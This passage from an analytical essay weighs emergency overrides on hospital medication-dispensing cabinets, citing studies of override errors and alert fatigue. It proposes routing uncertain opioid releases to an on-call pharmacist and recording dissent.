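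Overrides of real dispensing cabinets show why narrowing may be necessary. In *Evaluation of Medications Removed from Automated Dispensing Machines Using the Override Function*, Miller, Shah and colleagues studied a psychiatric hospital in the United States where a pharmacist normally reviewed each order before a nurse could take the drug. In urgent cases, nurses could override the machine for 23 listed medications. Nine of the 59 overrides from May to July 2006 involved medication errors, including two wrong drugs and two wrong doses. With so few overrides, the underlying error rate could be from about 8% to 27%. The paper gives no error rate for ordinary orders, so we can't tell how much danger the override added.

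Nurses also skipped other safeguards during overrides. They scanned the drug's barcode 63% of the time, compared with an average of 97%. In six cases, nobody had recorded why the patient needed the drug. The hospital then shortened the list of medications and required nurses to give an approved reason before an override. The review covers only the period before these changes, so it can't show whether they worked.

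The cabinet could similarly run its detector only after a nurse declares an emergency. If nurses did this 60 times a year, including all 30 true emergencies, the same detector would correctly identify 27 emergencies and raise one or two false alarms. However, this depends on nurses continuing to declare emergencies sparingly. Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*. Staff used the exception mechanism so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered its uses exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* describes Norwegian research in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

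Sending the case to a person replaces a condition that the cabinet can't judge with an event that it can record. If a pharmacist on call could confirm doses by video, the rule would be

G(release → (confirmed ∨ pharmacist_confirmed)),

and the verifier would no longer need a definition of severe pain. The pharmacist would still need a clear question to answer. Li and Zhao criticise instructions such as "complex cases go to a human" because they don't tell the person what to decide. Here the question could be whether waiting for the second nurse would do this patient more harm than relying on a check by video.

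The number of requests the pharmacist receives matters too. If the original detector chose which requests to send, the pharmacist would get about 526 a year, or ten a week, and roughly one in nineteen would be a true emergency. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) note in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that many studies have found clinicians often override medication alerts. A pharmacist who gets mostly false alarms may similarly start approving or refusing requests without much thought.

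The hospital should also avoid turning each of the pharmacist's decisions into a rule. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an AI assistant that asks its user what to do when its policies don't cover a situation, such as a seminar speaker who wants to appear by Zoom. It then uses the answer to refine its policies. This is convenient for seminars, but a hospital that did the same with opioids would turn a decision about one patient into a standing exception that nobody had tested.

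The remaining option is to leave the exception out and record the dissent. Legislatures leave records that help later readers interpret a law, but developers who write principles for AI systems keep no comparable record, as He and colleagues point out. The hospital could file the clause with the 57% vote, people's reasons on both sides and the detector's error rates. It could also state what would reopen the question, such as a more accurate way to locate nurses. Staff should be able to object anonymously. Li and Zhao warn that people may stop reporting failures candidly if a permanent record identifies them.

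For Maria's clause, the figures support having the on-call pharmacist decide. Most staff want the release, but support for the general clause is weak and the detector is far too inaccurate to act alone. The hospital can review the calls after a year. If the pharmacist has approved nearly all of them, either nurses are calling only when they should or the pharmacist is approving requests without checking them. To find out which, the hospital could add a few simulated requests with the wrong dose and see how many the pharmacist refuses.
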